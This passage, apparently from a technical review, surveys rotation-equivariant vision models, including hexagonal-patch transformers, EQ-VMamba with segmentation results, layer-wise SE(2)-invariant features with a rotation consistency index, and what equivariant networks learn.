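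In *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)*, Ông and Bökman (2026) extend the approach to other sets of rotations. They use hexagonal patches on a hexagonal grid, where turns of 60° are exact. They also prove that, with a single attention head, the constrained attention can still compute every equivariant function that ordinary attention can. On aerial photographs, their equivariant models did clearly better than ordinary ones when trained on 10% of the data, but the two differed very little when trained on all of it. These models had at most half a million weights, so the result may not hold for large ones.

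Mamba networks read an image as a sequence of patches and update a running memory at each step, so the reading order affects the result. VMamba, a version for images, reads along four paths, but rotating the image changes the order of patches along them. *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses four paths that are quarter turns of one another. Each path reads one copy of the features, and all four share the same weights. After a quarter turn of the image, the same sequences appear on different paths.

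The table compares the smaller VMamba with its equivariant version, EQ-VMamba, at labelling every pixel of an image. Each score is the percentage overlap between predicted and true regions. The first score in each pair is for the original images, and the second is for images rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

| Images | VMamba | EQ-VMamba |
|---|---|---|
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 78.4, 32.7 | 78.0, 78.0 |
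| Everyday photographs (PASCAL VOC) | 63.7, 40.4 | 64.5, 63.2 |
| Aerial photographs (Potsdam) | 53.2, 53.2 | 59.5, 59.5 |

EQ-VMamba loses 1.3 points on the everyday photographs because of subsampling. If a photograph's width or height is not a multiple of the network's total downsampling factor, rotating it changes how it divides into patches. Ordinary VMamba is already stable on the aerial photographs, where roads and roofs appear at every angle, yet the equivariant version is 6.3 points more accurate there. Sharing weights can therefore help even when the network has already learned to tolerate rotation from its training data.

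### Invariant features at every layer

Karella and colleagues take a different route from most of these designs and remove the angle in every layer. SE(2) in their title is the group of all shifts and rotations in the plane. At each position, a layer computes responses m₀, m₁, m₂ and so on with circular harmonics of those orders. It keeps their lengths and, for each order k, a feature based on

cos(θ_k − kθ₁),

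where θ_k is the direction of m_k. If θ₁ is 20° and θ₂ is 70°, the difference is 70° − 40° = 30°. Turning the image by 50° changes the directions to 70° and 170°, and the difference is 170° − 140° = 30° again. Because the results are ordinary invariant numbers, the rest of the network can use standard components. The cosine is the same for 30° and −30°, so these features ignore mirror flips as well.

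The method fails when m₁ is zero, which happens at the centre of a pattern that repeats every 90° or 120°. In an artificial task built from such patterns, the network did no better than guessing, while a version that could use other orders as its reference scored about 99%. Karella and colleagues found that a zero m₁ was extremely rare in the networks trained on real images.

Karella and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding features that keep the angle, even though discarding it in every layer should cause the butterfly problem, in which a network accepts a jumble of correctly shaped parts. They suggest that later layers can infer how parts are oriented from how neighbouring responses are arranged. Their filters are up to 15 pixels wide, so neighbouring responses overlap heavily, which probably helps. Recognising digits, textures and satellite images may also depend less on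 the exact arrangement of parts than recognising faces does.

To compare models, they use a rotation consistency index (RCI). It is the distance between a network's raw class scores z, before their conversion to probabilities, for an upright image and for its turned copy:

RCI = ‖z_turned − z_upright‖.

A lower index means greater consistency. On satellite photographs from the RESISC45 collection, the new design scored 1.66 and the E(2)-CNN scored 5.13. On galaxy images, the new design scored 0.27 and the E(2)-CNN scored 0.82, although the E(2)-CNN was about one point more accurate.

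The index depends on the scale of the scores. If the scores for two classes change from (4, 1) to (3, 1), the index is 1. Doubling every score raises the index to 2 without changing the network's answers. Dividing by the typical distance between the scores of different images would make comparisons between networks fairer.

Karella and colleagues also tried LEE-style measures and report, without figures or explanation, that these were less sensitive for comparing equivariant models. One likely reason is that LEE measures the rate of change at the start of a rotation, which should be close to zero for all equivariant networks, while the index also picks up errors that appear only at larger angles. If they applied LEE to probabilities, confident predictions would have hidden further differences.

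### What a network learns when the copies are free

To test their interpretation of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely modelled on it, with rotation symmetry built in. Half the units had 16 rotated copies, and the other half were forced to be invariant to rotation. In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, they found counterparts of several of InceptionV1's families of rotated units: detectors for curves, object boundaries, fur parting in a particular direction and small sharp bulges.

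The architecture guaranteed that the network would contain rotated copies of each template and that their weights would turn together, so the evidence comes from what the templates detect. The architecture did not force the network to learn templates for curves or fur, so the match with the feature families in InceptionV1 suggests that these families are useful for recognising photographs and are not peculiar to one training run of that model. Olah and colleagues regard the match as a successful prediction, but they judged it by eye, and the network, which they did not try to tune, had very low accuracy. Similar features can also have different wiring, so the experiment supports the families more than the particular circuits that the researchers read from the weights.

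Worrall and colleagues trained a harmonic network to find object boundaries. Few filters in its first layer were rotated copies of one another, whereas ordinary networks learn many such copies. Apparently, a network does not learn rotated copies separately when its architecture already supplies the rotations.
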